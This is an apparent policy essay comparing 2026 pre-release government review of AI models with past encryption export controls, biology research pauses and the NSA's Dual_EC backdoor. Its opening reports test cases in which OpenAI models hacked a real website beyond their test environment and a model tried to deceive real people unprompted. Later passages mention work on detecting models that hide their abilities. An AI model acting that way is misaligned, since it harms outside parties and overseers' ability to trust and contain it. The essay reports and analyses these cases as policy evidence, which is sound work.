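Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* describes another case at Irregular, a private testing firm. OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company they were supposed to attack.

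AI testers risk setting off the danger they are looking for, since they have to remove the safeguards to learn what a model can do. Reviewers of cryptography papers didn't run that risk. But the tests also showed AISI, for the first time, a model trying to deceive real people in this way without being told to, which no questionnaire would have revealed. Both developers could start investigating within days.

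### Encryption that anyone could buy abroad

Containment fails most plainly when an adversary can get equivalent technology elsewhere. In June 1999, while the United States still restricted exports of strong encryption, Lance Hoffman of George Washington University and colleagues published a survey listing 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, up from 656 in late 1997. At least 167 used strong ciphers that American companies could not freely export. On average, the foreign products were about as good as the American ones. Some of Hoffman's co-authors worked for Network Associates, which owned PGP and wanted to sell it abroad, but anyone could check whether a listed product existed.

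Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar repeated the survey in 2016, when some American and British officials wanted companies to build in access for the police. They found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. The total can't be compared directly with Hoffman's because the two teams searched differently. But both surveys support the conclusion that a criminal or a foreign ministry that wanted strong encryption could get it, whatever American law required of American firms.

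A list of products does not show how many people used them. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their computer, and in the 1990s that was usually American software. The controls therefore probably delayed default encryption of ordinary traffic, though they did little to stop a determined adversary. Since the NSA depended on sorting huge volumes of ordinary traffic, that delay may have helped it more than the failure to stop determined adversaries hurt it.

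The delay harmed the public long afterwards. Besides limiting secret keys to 40 bits, the export rules had generally set a 512-bit limit on the longer public keys that a browser and a website use to set up a connection. Programmers built a weak "export" mode into their software alongside the strong one. The export mode became unnecessary in 2000, but many companies never removed it.

The export rule was still putting Americans at risk fifteen years after the government dropped it. In March 2015 a team of researchers from France, Spain and Microsoft announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could interfere with a connection could push some browsers and websites into the old export mode, even though both sides were capable of strong encryption. Breaking a 512-bit key, a serious project in the 1990s, now took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of websites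 with valid security certificates still accepted the weak keys, including the NSA's public website. In May, David Adrian and colleagues described a related flaw, Logjam, which affected about 8% of the million most popular websites that used encryption.

Cryptography also offers a rare measure of how long a secret lead lasts when nobody leaks. James Ellis, at the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the idea of public-key cryptography around 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks devised what amounts to RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept both secret until 1997, but Diffie and Hellman published the idea in 1976, and the inventors of RSA described their system in 1977. Nearly perfect secrecy therefore gave GCHQ a lead of about six years on the idea and four on the method.

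Biologists can rediscover each other's work too. The two H5N1 teams got their results at almost the same time, though they shared a funder and knew the same literature. Suppressing one paper would have left the other available to publish. Nobody has a comparable measure for deemed exports, because an engineer who carries knowledge home leaves no record of it.

### How long an AI lead lasts

In July 2026 the British and American testers assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, before its developer, Moonshot, made the weights public. Moonshot had released it as a hosted model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. When given 41 known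 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 tried to exploit them and its safeguards did not stop it, but it never gained full control of the program. The best models did so in 20 cases on average.

The testers had found a model that would help a hacker but was not yet as good at hacking as its American rivals. They had no means of delaying the release of its weights, and their finding that it lagged behind was soon out of date. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models about equal on three new simulated networks, though neither could finish the hardest one. The Commerce Department had required a licence for foreign access to Mythos 5 in June, but by November anyone in the world could download a model that hacked about as well in these tests.

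Other estimates of the lag differ, mainly because they measure different things. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for models released in the first nine months of 2025. *Open-weight models*, a collection from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October estimate of 6 to 7 months in hacking. In May, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months in general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, which combines 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on private questions but only 4 to 6 on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the private figure may be more accurate. The shortest estimate, 93 days, comes from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

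A 30-day review takes a share of the lead equal to 30 divided by the lag in days. For a four-month lag, or about 122 days, that share is about 25%.

| Estimate | What it measured | Lag | 30 days as a share of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | 14% to 25% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | 14% to 16% |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5 | About 5 months | 20% |
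| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | 25% |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | 10% to 12% |
| EconoTimes | General ability | 93 days | 32% |

A seventh to a quarter of the lead is a fair summary for hacking, the ability that the June order covers. If a 13-day partner stage like GPT-5.6's followed a full 30-day review, the public would wait 43 days, or 20% to 35% of a lead of 4 to 7 months.

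The June order can shorten defenders' head start over attackers because the government gets 30 days with a model before trusted partners get access. Suppose an American model is ready on November 1 and a Chinese open-weight model will match it on April 1. Without a review, the partners could use the American model for five months before attackers got an equivalent without safeguards. With the review, they would start on December 1 and have four months. A review meant to help defenders would take away a fifth of their time, unless officials shared what they learned or ran their tests while the developer was still finishing the model.

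The calculation assumes that the Chinese developer's timetable is independent of the American one, which may be wrong. If Chinese developers train their models partly on answers from American models, a later American release would delay them too, and the review would shorten the lead by less.

### Whether defenders used the time

Supporters of review can reply that a short delay gives defenders enough time to repair their systems, and UK AISI itself treats the lag as preparation time. This argument holds only if defenders use the time.

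Review has sometimes found a danger and kept it contained. Researchers who used AI to disguise dangerous proteins worked with the makers of DNA-screening software, who installed a fix before the paper appeared. OpenAI also repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day. In both cases, a small number of companies ran the vulnerable software and could update it themselves.

Repair is slower when millions of people have to install the fix. A private warning about the FREAK flaw let the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fix their part in January 2015, two months before the public announcement. But Apple's Safari and the browser on many Android phones were still vulnerable when the announcement came, and Apple shipped its fix about a week later.

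AI may have made that gap more dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could identify security flaws in Firefox from repairs that developers had published in the source code but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can therefore learn of a flaw from its repair, and a month of early access does little good if users don't receive the updates until the following month.

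The Fable 5 episode does not make a good case for delay. For two weeks, the government's intervention also took Mythos 5 away from the partners who used it to defend software, the people early access is supposed to favour. Britain, meanwhile, was trying frontier models on its own networks. On June 12, the day of the directive, its technology ministry (DSIT) and national cyber-security agency (NCSC) published *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), which explained that tests in simulated environments are limited in what they can reveal.

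Some defenders would prefer openness to a head start. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's model attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If Papadatos is right about hospitals, a 30-day review is also too short for them to adapt.

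The evidence so far suggests that a short delay helps those who run their own software and employ people to fix it, but it has done less for everyone downstream. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws, but the benefit to users depends on how many of those flaws have been fixed on their machines.

### What would settle the dispute

Measuring how well reviewers detect danger requires test cases with known answers. A journal could mix a few fake manuscripts, designed by experts to look dangerous, into its normal submissions and count how many its editors catch. AI testers have begun to do something similar. In December 2025, UK AISI published an "auditing game" in which it tested ten methods for detecting models that hide their abilities. CAISI and the NSA could run the same kind of trial on their own tests and publish the share of hidden abilities they found, without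 revealing the tasks.

Officials could also publish simple totals: how many models they tested before release, how many raised concerns, what the developers changed and how long it took. CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations includes none of these details. If the totals showed that testers regularly found serious faults that the developers had missed, the case for early access would be strong, regardless of whether officials should have the power to block a release.

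The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro created a natural experiment on containment. Partners had Mythos 5 from June, with an interruption, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of similar skill, in November. The result depends on what share of the flaws that partners found with Mythos 5 remained in the software that hospitals, banks and utilities were running when the weights came out. If most were gone, the head start worked, and critics of a short delay would have to concede that. If most remained, the public was hardly safer even though partners had had the tool for months, and adding 30 days at the start would not have changed that.

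## Does review deter open research?

Government restrictions have held up university research, raised the cost of studying dangerous germs and pushed some product development abroad. But they did not shrink the fields they covered. Academic cryptography grew throughout the years of export control, and so did research on anthrax and Ebola after Congress tightened the rules on them in 2001 and 2002. In AI, most of the losses documented in 2026 were product delays that lasted weeks.

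### Projects that nobody counts

A scientist who drops an idea because of a rule publishes no paper about it and often tells nobody. She may not know herself how much the rule mattered if she was also short of money and her best student had just left.

Researchers can survey scientists instead, but people who feel threatened have more reason to answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scientists have given up a project because of a rule. If 60% of those 100 answer a survey and only 20% of the others do, the survey gets 60 + 180 = 240 replies, and a quarter of them report an abandoned project, although the true share is a tenth. Fear can also lower the reported share, since a foreign scientist worried about her visa may not want to tell a stranger which topics she avoids.

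Comparing a field before and after a rule is also difficult, because other conditions usually change at the same time. After the anthrax letters of 2001, for example, the U.S. government both restricted work on dangerous pathogens and spent much more on it. A count of deterred work should also exclude the dangerous experiments that a rule was meant to stop.

### The biology pauses

The 2014 funding pause is the restriction whose affected projects are easiest to count, because the government paid for the work and knew who was doing it. HHS, the federal health department, said at the time that NIH had first identified 18 projects and asked the lead scientists in writing to assess whether the pause applied to their experiments. The number later rose to 21. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told reporters in December 2017 that 10 of the 21 had eventually received money through case-by-case exemptions,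 according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The other 11 still had no exemption after three years. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies* reports that officials had still not decided what to do about a handful of flu and MERS studies on the day they lifted the pause.

Eleven projects is very few for an agency that supports tens of thousands, though it may be a large share of a small specialty. Ron Fouchier, whose H5N1 paper had started the argument, hoped in 2017 to resubmit proposals on two kinds of bird flu. The proposals had been approved and then frozen.

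People disagree about whether the 11 stopped projects were a loss, and counting them cannot resolve the disagreement. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, told a reporter that experiments of this kind "have done almost nothing to improve our preparedness for pandemic" and wanted the ban extended to privately funded work. Samuel Stanley, the chairman of the government's biosecurity board, thought the experiments helped scientists recognise dangerous strains before they arose naturally.

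The count also excludes anyone who expected the pause and never applied. The flu researchers' own moratorium of 2012 suggests that restraint can extend well beyond what anyone first asks for. It was planned for 60 days, but Cossins, in *Bird Flu Research to Resume*, reports that 40 of the researchers ended it only after a year, when they judged that its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others.

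Dias and colleagues studied research output under the laws of 2001 and 2002 that controlled who could possess and handle listed pathogens. These laws regulated laboratories and did not require anyone to review papers, so they are only a rough guide to the effects of review. The researchers compared the number of papers on anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus with the number on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital germ that the laws did not cover. *Pathogen Security*, a review of the subject, gives their figures for papers per million dollars of funding. Dividing a million dollars by each figure gives the average cost of a paper.

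| | Papers per $1 million, before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost of a paper, before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

The cost per paper also rose for research on *Klebsiella*, which the laws did not cover. If that increase is a fair measure of the general trend, the cost of an anthrax paper rose by a further factor of about 3.7, and the cost of an Ebola paper by a further factor of about 1.5.

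The laws probably do not explain all of the remainder. Funding for the field rose sharply after 2001, and a new laboratory spends a good deal before it publishes anything. Dias and colleagues called their own data soft, and they did not look at what kind of research the money funded. The yearly number of papers on both pathogens went up, and new authors kept joining the field. The government seems to have gotten more research but paid more per paper, which is a real cost but different from driving scientists away.

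### What university contracts show

The best evidence on export controls comes from two surveys of contracts. The Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), which represents research universities on federal funding rules, picked 20 universities and asked them to report awards that restricted publication or the use of foreign researchers. Both groups lobby for universities, but they chose the sample beforehand, so the most aggrieved universities could not select themselves, and they counted contract clauses rather than collecting opinions.

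The AAU/COGR Task Force's *Restrictions on Research Awards* covers about six months from August 2003. The same universities took part again in the second half of 2007 for COGR and AAU's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008). A COGR presentation reports how the later negotiations had turned out by May 2008.

| | 2003–04 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive clauses | 138 | 180 |
| Limits on publication | 105 | 91 |
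| Limits on foreign researchers | 29 | 26 |
| Export-control clauses and other limits on access | 4 | 63 |
| University refused the award | 15 | 16 |
| University accepted the clause as written | 40 | 38 |
| The two sides agreed on other wording | 60 | 84 |
| Still negotiating | 23 | 42 |

The whole increase came from export-control clauses and other limits on access. Clauses on publication and foreign nationals became slightly less common. COGR and AAU concede that part of the rise may reflect better reporting and university lawyers who had learned what to look for. Neither survey counted awards without such clauses, so nobody can calculate from them what share of federal research was affected.

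In both surveys, universities turned down roughly one award in eight among the cases they had settled. Delay was much more common. In the earlier survey, 55 of the 74 cases with a recorded time took more than a month to resolve, and 22 of those took more than three months. In 2007 the average was 67 days. Professors can't hire students for a project while they wait for the contract, so some students finish their theses late.

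One university spent seven months persuading the Defense Department to soften a publication clause in a multimillion-dollar subcontract. The department then announced that no foreigners could work on the project, although the university and the company it was working for thought they had settled that point long before. When the AAU/COGR Task Force published its report, the university seemed likely to give up the subcontract.

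Many of the restrictions reached universities through companies. In 2003–04, 77 of the 138 clauses came with Defense Department money passed on by companies. One Air Force clause, which required official approval before a foreigner could work on a project, appeared 13 times in subcontracts from companies and never in a direct agency award. Some of these clauses required companies to pass them on, so it is hard to know how many the companies included out of caution rather than obligation. COGR and AAU also found that government contracting officers added restrictions to protect themselves, whether or not the restrictions suited the work, so a chilling effect among officials also limited scientists.

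### Few refusals, and some avoidance

The Commerce Department almost never refused a deemed-export licence in these years. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) reports 4, 9, 6, 4 and 1 refusals over five successive years, out of roughly 900 applications a year. The department had set up the committee after receiving 311 public comments, many of them hostile, on its inspector general's plan to tighten the rule. Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, chaired the committee.

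The small number of refusals is weak evidence that the rule did little harm, because just three companies filed 54% of recent applications. Thousands of American firms and laboratories employ foreign engineers. Most of them evidently did not know about the rule, did not need a licence, or had found ways to work without one. The application figures don't show which ways they used. Some are harmless, such as sticking to publishable research, but others are what critics fear, such as giving the job to somebody with a green card.

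An approved licence can deter too. The committee imagines a company that wants a foreign scientist, the best candidate, to lead a project. Commerce approves the licence on condition that she does not see certain information. She can no longer lead the project properly, so the company hires someone else, but the government still counts the licence as approved.

The committee also warned that a company with laboratories around the world could move its research outside the United States. It cited surveys in which most firms planning new laboratories intended to build them in India or China, but acknowledged that their reasons varied. Wages and growing markets would be enough to explain many of those decisions. The committee proposed controlling fewer technologies more strictly and letting approved "trusted entities" move staff and knowledge freely. The NFTC (2008), a trade association, reported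 that it and eleven other business groups doubted that the proposals were practical.

The National Academies' *Beyond "Fortress America"* (2009) argued more forcefully that export controls were harming American science. It relies mostly on cases, and the best of them involve weapons rules, which are stricter than the Commerce Department's. In one, the rules clearly changed what companies built and where. Congress put commercial satellites on the munitions list in 1999. Three years later the French manufacturer Alcatel Space announced that it would avoid the American rules by building satellites without American parts. It launched the first in 2005, and several European rivals adopted the same approach.

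In another case, engineers on Boeing's 787 airliner were afraid to vouch for knowledge they were free to use. Many of them had worked on the B-2 stealth bomber twenty years earlier and would not guarantee that none of their know-how came from it. So lawyers searched through documents from the 1970s, and some engineers had to devise new tests to prove facts that everyone in the industry already knew.

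The report also concludes that the deemed-export rule makes American universities less attractive to the best foreign researchers and prevents chance collaborations. Two scientists at a conference might discover that one has the equipment to solve the other's problem, then drop the idea because they would have to wait a month for a licence. This is plausible, but nobody records such losses. The National Academies go further and blame the government's rules for driving skilled jobs abroad, a claim that would need numbers to support it.

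A later study did measure researchers' output, but it examined the effect of investigations, not licensing. From 2018 NIH investigated scientists suspected of hiding ties to foreign institutions, mostly Chinese ones. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* compares American scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with a control group. The work of those with Chinese collaborators lost impact on several citation-based measures, even when the researchers excluded papers on COVID. They could not tell whether the work had got worse or other scientists had become reluctant to cite it. An investigation that can end a career is much more frightening than a licence application, so the study is a poor guide to the size of a licensing rule's effect. It does show that government suspicion can affect scientists who have done nothing wrong, since most of the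 people it tracked were never accused of anything.

### Encryption written abroad

The better evidence that American rules moved encryption work abroad comes from people who arranged their work around those rules. The previous section's list of foreign products does not show this, because a German company might have written its software anyway. In the 1990s John Gilmore, a Californian programmer, started FreeS/WAN, a project to encrypt internet traffic on Linux computers. Programmers outside the United States wrote the code, and the project turned away even small corrections from Americans so that nobody could claim the software was an American export. The OpenBSD project advertised that its operating system came from Canada for the same reason. In 1999 RSA Data Security opened a subsidiary in Australia, with two Australian programmers who had already written a free encryption library, so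 that it could sell strong encryption worldwide.

The rules also affected teaching. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to discuss encryption software in his course on computing and the law. He complained in a 1996 lawsuit that the rules interfered with his admitting foreign students to the course.

Open research in cryptography grew during the 1980s. Around 1982 the field produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The Crypto conference began in Santa Barbara in 1981, a European conference soon followed, and by 1988 cryptographers had their own journal. Two of the field's most important ideas date from 1985: elliptic-curve cryptography, which gives strong protection with short keys, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement is true without revealing why. Both were published openly while the State Department still treated encryption products as munitions.

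Cryptography's growth does not prove that the controls deterred nobody, because demand from banks and then from the internet was drawing people into the field, which might have grown faster without them. But under the voluntary scheme that the Public Cryptography Study Group designed, authors had withdrawn only three of about 200 papers by 1984, so it is hard to see a large deterrent effect. The controls discouraged Americans from building cryptography much more than from publishing about it.

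### Delayed models and deterred science

The directive of June 12, 2026 cut off Anthropic's customers and foreign employees from two models. Members of Congress (2026) then pointed out that businesses, public agencies and researchers had come to rely on such models, including to find and fix software flaws. They also asked Commerce whether it meant to send similar letters to other developers, which no developer could have determined from public rules.

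Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the effect "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" in a Politico interview summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). His description fit the two leading developers at the time, but only briefly. Fable 5 came back on July 1 and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, so for 27 days at least one leading model was restricted.

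Some of the effects lasted longer than the suspension. Anthropic's stricter new filter probably affected security researchers most, because their honest questions look most like an attacker's. Companies also became careful about what they said. Industry representatives told Politico that they hesitated to press the White House for an explanation in case it responded with export controls, and one adviser to the big laboratories described them as "walking on eggshells". This is a chilling effect on criticism of the government, but it doesn't show that anyone abandoned an experiment.

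What happened in June was mostly a product delay. Frontier developers already keep their models' weights and much of their training methodology secret for commercial reasons, and a 30-day review can't suppress a paper that a company never intended to write. Comparing Fable 5 directly with Hellman's papers would exaggerate the harm to science, whatever the harm to Anthropic's customers.

Research does suffer when a government order interrupts outsiders' access to a model they are studying. Suppose a university team is halfway through testing whether Fable 5 gives worse medical advice in Spanish than in English. If the model is unavailable for 19 days, the team has to wait, and if it returns with different safeguards, the team may have to start again because the earlier answers came from what is in effect a different product. Developers also change their models without government involvement,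 so such teams already face this problem, but a sudden order gives them no time to finish.

If officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, as reported, outside researchers also lost material to build on. The companies became more secretive about their cryptography research between July and December too, though for a good reason. If the government asked them to stop looking for weaknesses, this would be the clearest attempt in 2026 to deter research itself.

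The effect on science would be larger if officials extended the framework to open-weight models, as they told companies in August they might. Academics who study how a model works inside need its weights, which a hosted service doesn't provide. Most of them could tolerate a month's delay, but a developer that withheld its weights entirely to avoid review would do much more damage to research, even if officials never refused a release.

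### Whether a clear exclusion is enough

Supporters of controls reply that a well-drawn exclusion can protect open research and still control the dangerous part. Universities have had such an exclusion for fundamental research for forty years, and it mostly works. The University of Houston's *Post-award Stage*, a guide for its own researchers, says that most academic research is exempt from export controls. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee agreed that the exclusion had greatly reduced the burden on universities. It disliked the definition of fundamental research, but wanted to keep that definition unless the government adopted the committee's whole plan.

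The National Academies' *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016) notes that the exclusion does not cover the tools of research. A university also loses the exclusion if it lets a sponsor decide what it may publish. Nineteen of the 20 universities in the first survey had a formal policy against accepting limits on publication. They nevertheless accepted 29 such clauses as written, usually after long negotiations and because they would otherwise have lost the money. A handful of universities accepted most of these clauses.

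A sponsor can also add requirements after work has begun. One university had worked for a year under a subcontract with acceptable terms when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked that every publication carry a warning that it might contain export-controlled information. The university considered its part of the work fundamental research and objected, as did another university on the project.

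Universities disagree about what the rule permits. COGR and AAU found that one university would accept restrictive wording that another rejected in similar circumstances. In June 2008 the Defense Department told its offices that fundamental research should carry such restrictions only rarely and with senior approval. But when the GAO reviewed the subject again in 2020, universities still complained that the government's guidance on export controls suited companies better than universities.

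The exclusion therefore seems to have prevented most of the harm. The harm that remained came largely from sponsors, contractors and officials who were more cautious than the rule required. A softer form of review might not avoid this harm. Some grants gave the government only a right to object to a paper, but many universities worried about those too, because a scientist who wants another grant may feel she has to give in.

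AI has no equivalent exclusion to test. The June 12 letter exempted nobody, and a university cannot check whether the August framework protects academic users, because the framework is secret. A useful exclusion would have to name the people it covers, such as outside researchers who already have access when a restriction begins. It would also have to state plainly that developers may lawfully keep giving these researchers access, or the developers' lawyers will advise ending it.

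### Records that would answer the question

Universities could cheaply answer part of this question by repeating the contract survey and this time counting every federal award, with or without a restriction. Restrictive clauses would be an irritation if they appeared in 1% of awards, but at 20% they would be shaping what American laboratories study.

In biology, researchers could follow the scientists behind the 21 paused projects and compare them with others whose proposals scored about as well but fell just outside the pause. Ten years of papers, grants and job moves would show whether the paused group left the field or the country. NIH could allow a larger study by publishing a list of the projects it has put on hold since June 2025.

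Occasional changes to the deemed-export rule make it possible to test whether the rule deters companies. When Commerce stops requiring a licence for a technology, companies that had been keeping foreign engineers away from it should start assigning them to it. If their staffing does not change, the rule was probably not deterring them.

For AI, developers could publish the dates when each model passed their own tests, when the government finished its review, and when the model was released to the public. That would separate the delay caused by officials from the delay developers would have chosen anyway. To measure the effect on science, someone would need to draw a random sample of outside researchers before the next restriction, ask them about their current projects, and ask again six months later. A project reported the first time but not the second would be the first direct evidence of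 a paper that was never written.

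## Can the review be captured?

Earlier reviews of dual-use research include one well-supported case of a reviewing agency weakening a public safeguard, and several cases of people judging work in which they had a stake. The 2026 arrangements for pre-release access to AI models create similar conflicts of interest. No public evidence proves that officials or companies exploited these conflicts, but officials have withheld most of the records that could show whether they did.

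### An agency with two missions

The NSA has to keep American communications secret and read foreign ones, and both jobs often depend on the same mathematics. Its work on the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s served both. According to the agency's declassified history, it helped IBM strengthen the cipher against every attack except trying all the keys, then tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. American banks got a sound cipher, but its key was short enough that a rich government could hope to find it by trying every possibility.

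The NSA got more from Lotus, whose Notes program handled email and documents for many large organisations. In January 1996 Lotus announced that its international edition would use 64-bit keys, although the export rules generally allowed only 40. In return, the program encrypted 24 of the 64 bits with an NSA public key and sent them with the message. The agency could decrypt those 24 bits and search for only the other 40, while anyone else had to search for all 64, which meant trying about 16.8 million times as many keys.

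Lotus disclosed the arrangement, but many customers missed the news. In 1997 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that Swedish members of parliament and tax officials used Notes without knowing about the NSA's advantage. The agency had used a licence requirement to obtain something no licensing rule mentioned, although one can argue that this was not capture, because one purpose of the controls was to preserve the NSA's ability to read foreign messages. The government had tried to obtain something similar by persuasion with the Clipper chip.

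Dual_EC, a method of generating random numbers, is a clearer case. Programs need random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys without breaking the cipher. In 2006 NIST included Dual_EC in a federal standard that the NSA had helped to write, although Dual_EC was much slower than the three alternatives in the same document.

The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. It is easy to multiply a point on the curve by a number but practically impossible to work backwards to the number. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It publishes most of the digits of *sQ* as its output and uses *sP* to set its next secret number. Suppose the person who chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can take the output and multiply:

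*d* × *sQ* = *s* × *dQ* = *sP*

The result reveals the generator's next secret number and therefore all its later output. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, but an ordinary computer can quickly try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone of keeping *d*, and nobody could have told from the standard whether anyone had. In September 2013, *The New York Times* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated that the agency had planted the weakness. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC, and it later removed the algorithm from the standard. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

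The mathematics and the NSA's part in the standard are beyond dispute. The NSA's intention has to be inferred, since the agency has never admitted to holding *d*. The inference is strong because the NSA kept supporting Dual_EC for six years after the warning, even though its duty to protect American systems gave it good reason to stop. Michael Wertheimer, its former research director, later called that support "regrettable".

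The weakness also harmed Americans. In December 2015 the network-equipment maker Juniper disclosed that somebody had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's point *Q* with another, so whoever knew the matching *d* could read customers' traffic.

Two sets of advisers proposed remedies. A panel appointed by President Obama recommended in 2013 that the government move the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive branches in 2016, though it set up a cybersecurity directorate in 2019. In 2014 NIST's outside advisers recommended that it hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

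### What the NSA wants from AI models

The NSA may want the abilities it is supposed to assess. In April 2026, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cited two sources who said the agency was already using Mythos Preview. The sources did not know how the agency was using it, and most organisations with the model were using it to look for flaws in their own systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the *Financial Times* later reported that the NSA was using the model to attack foreign systems, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources.

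Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered. According to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the office of Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, the director also decides when to share the government's assessments with developers and researchers. An agency that wanted early access to hacking tools would benefit from a low threshold for coverage, and it would benefit from sharing little if it wanted to keep its findings to itself.

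Suppose that on the third day of a 30-day review, a model finds a flaw in a router that companies use worldwide. The NSA can tell the manufacturer and lose a way into foreign networks once customers install the patch, or it can say nothing. The order's clearinghouse can distribute a patch only if someone reports the flaw.

The government has for years had a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret, and it published the rules in 2017. Several agencies weigh the flaw's value for intelligence against the danger to the public. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review. That is reassuring about most flaws, but keeping even one secret can do great harm. The agency reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years. Someone stole the agency's code for exploiting the flaw and published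 it, and in May 2017 the WannaCry worm used that code to disrupt British hospitals and many other organisations. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a *Fortune* account, cites a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls on Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. If that report and the ones from April are both true, the agency was using Mythos while urging the government to restrict other people's access. That looks bad, but security concerns could explain it. Officials had approved 111 organisations to use Mythos, many of them overseas, and Anthropic then told the officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one organisation, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. News reports named SK Telecom, which denied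 any such ties. An agency that has seen what a model can do may also have good reason to fear others using it.

The NSA's conduct in December counts in its favour, because it urged a quick move to stronger ciphers even though this meant giving up some of its future ability to read foreign messages. However, Anthropic and OpenAI already knew about the weaknesses, so the agency could not have kept them to itself for long.

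If VandeHei is right that only the NSA has the people for this work, the government has little choice but to rely on it. NIST was in a similar position in 2006, when it depended on the NSA for expertise and could not easily overrule it. CAISI, which is part of NIST, could give a second opinion, but its budget is only $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts that at about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

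### Interested advisers

Export officials have long taken advice from the companies they regulate. The Commerce Department has standing technical advisory committees on subjects such as electronics and materials, with members from industry and government. It needs their advice because few officials know which chipmaking tools are already on sale in Japan. But a manufacturer that says foreign rivals sell an equivalent product is also arguing that it should be allowed to export its own.

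Advisers who stand to gain from their advice can still be right. In the late 1990s William Crowell, a former deputy director of the NSA, led a government advisory panel that recommended looser rules on encryption exports. At the time he ran Cylink, an encryption company that would benefit from the change, but the National Research Council's panel had already reached the same conclusion. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee's plan for "trusted entities" would also have suited large companies with many foreign engineers, but business groups doubted it and the Commerce Department did not adopt it.

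In biology, NIH paid for research, ran the office that supported the biosecurity board and advised on whether to follow the board's recommendations. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publishing Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper in 2012, complained to NIH afterwards that the meeting's agenda and choice of speakers had favoured publication. His complaint is an allegation by someone who attended the meeting but was on the losing side of the vote.

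A case from 2016 is better documented. During the funding pause, NIH staff asked EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, whether the pause covered its work on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and offered to stop and tell NIH if any altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The Intercept, a news site, obtained the correspondence and reported that NIH had put very similar wording into the grant, so the reviewed organisation had in effect drafted its own safety rule. NIH said in 2021 that one experiment had triggered the rule and that EcoHealth had not reported it promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said the viruses in those experiments were too different from the COVID virus to have turned into it.

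### Who helped design the AI framework

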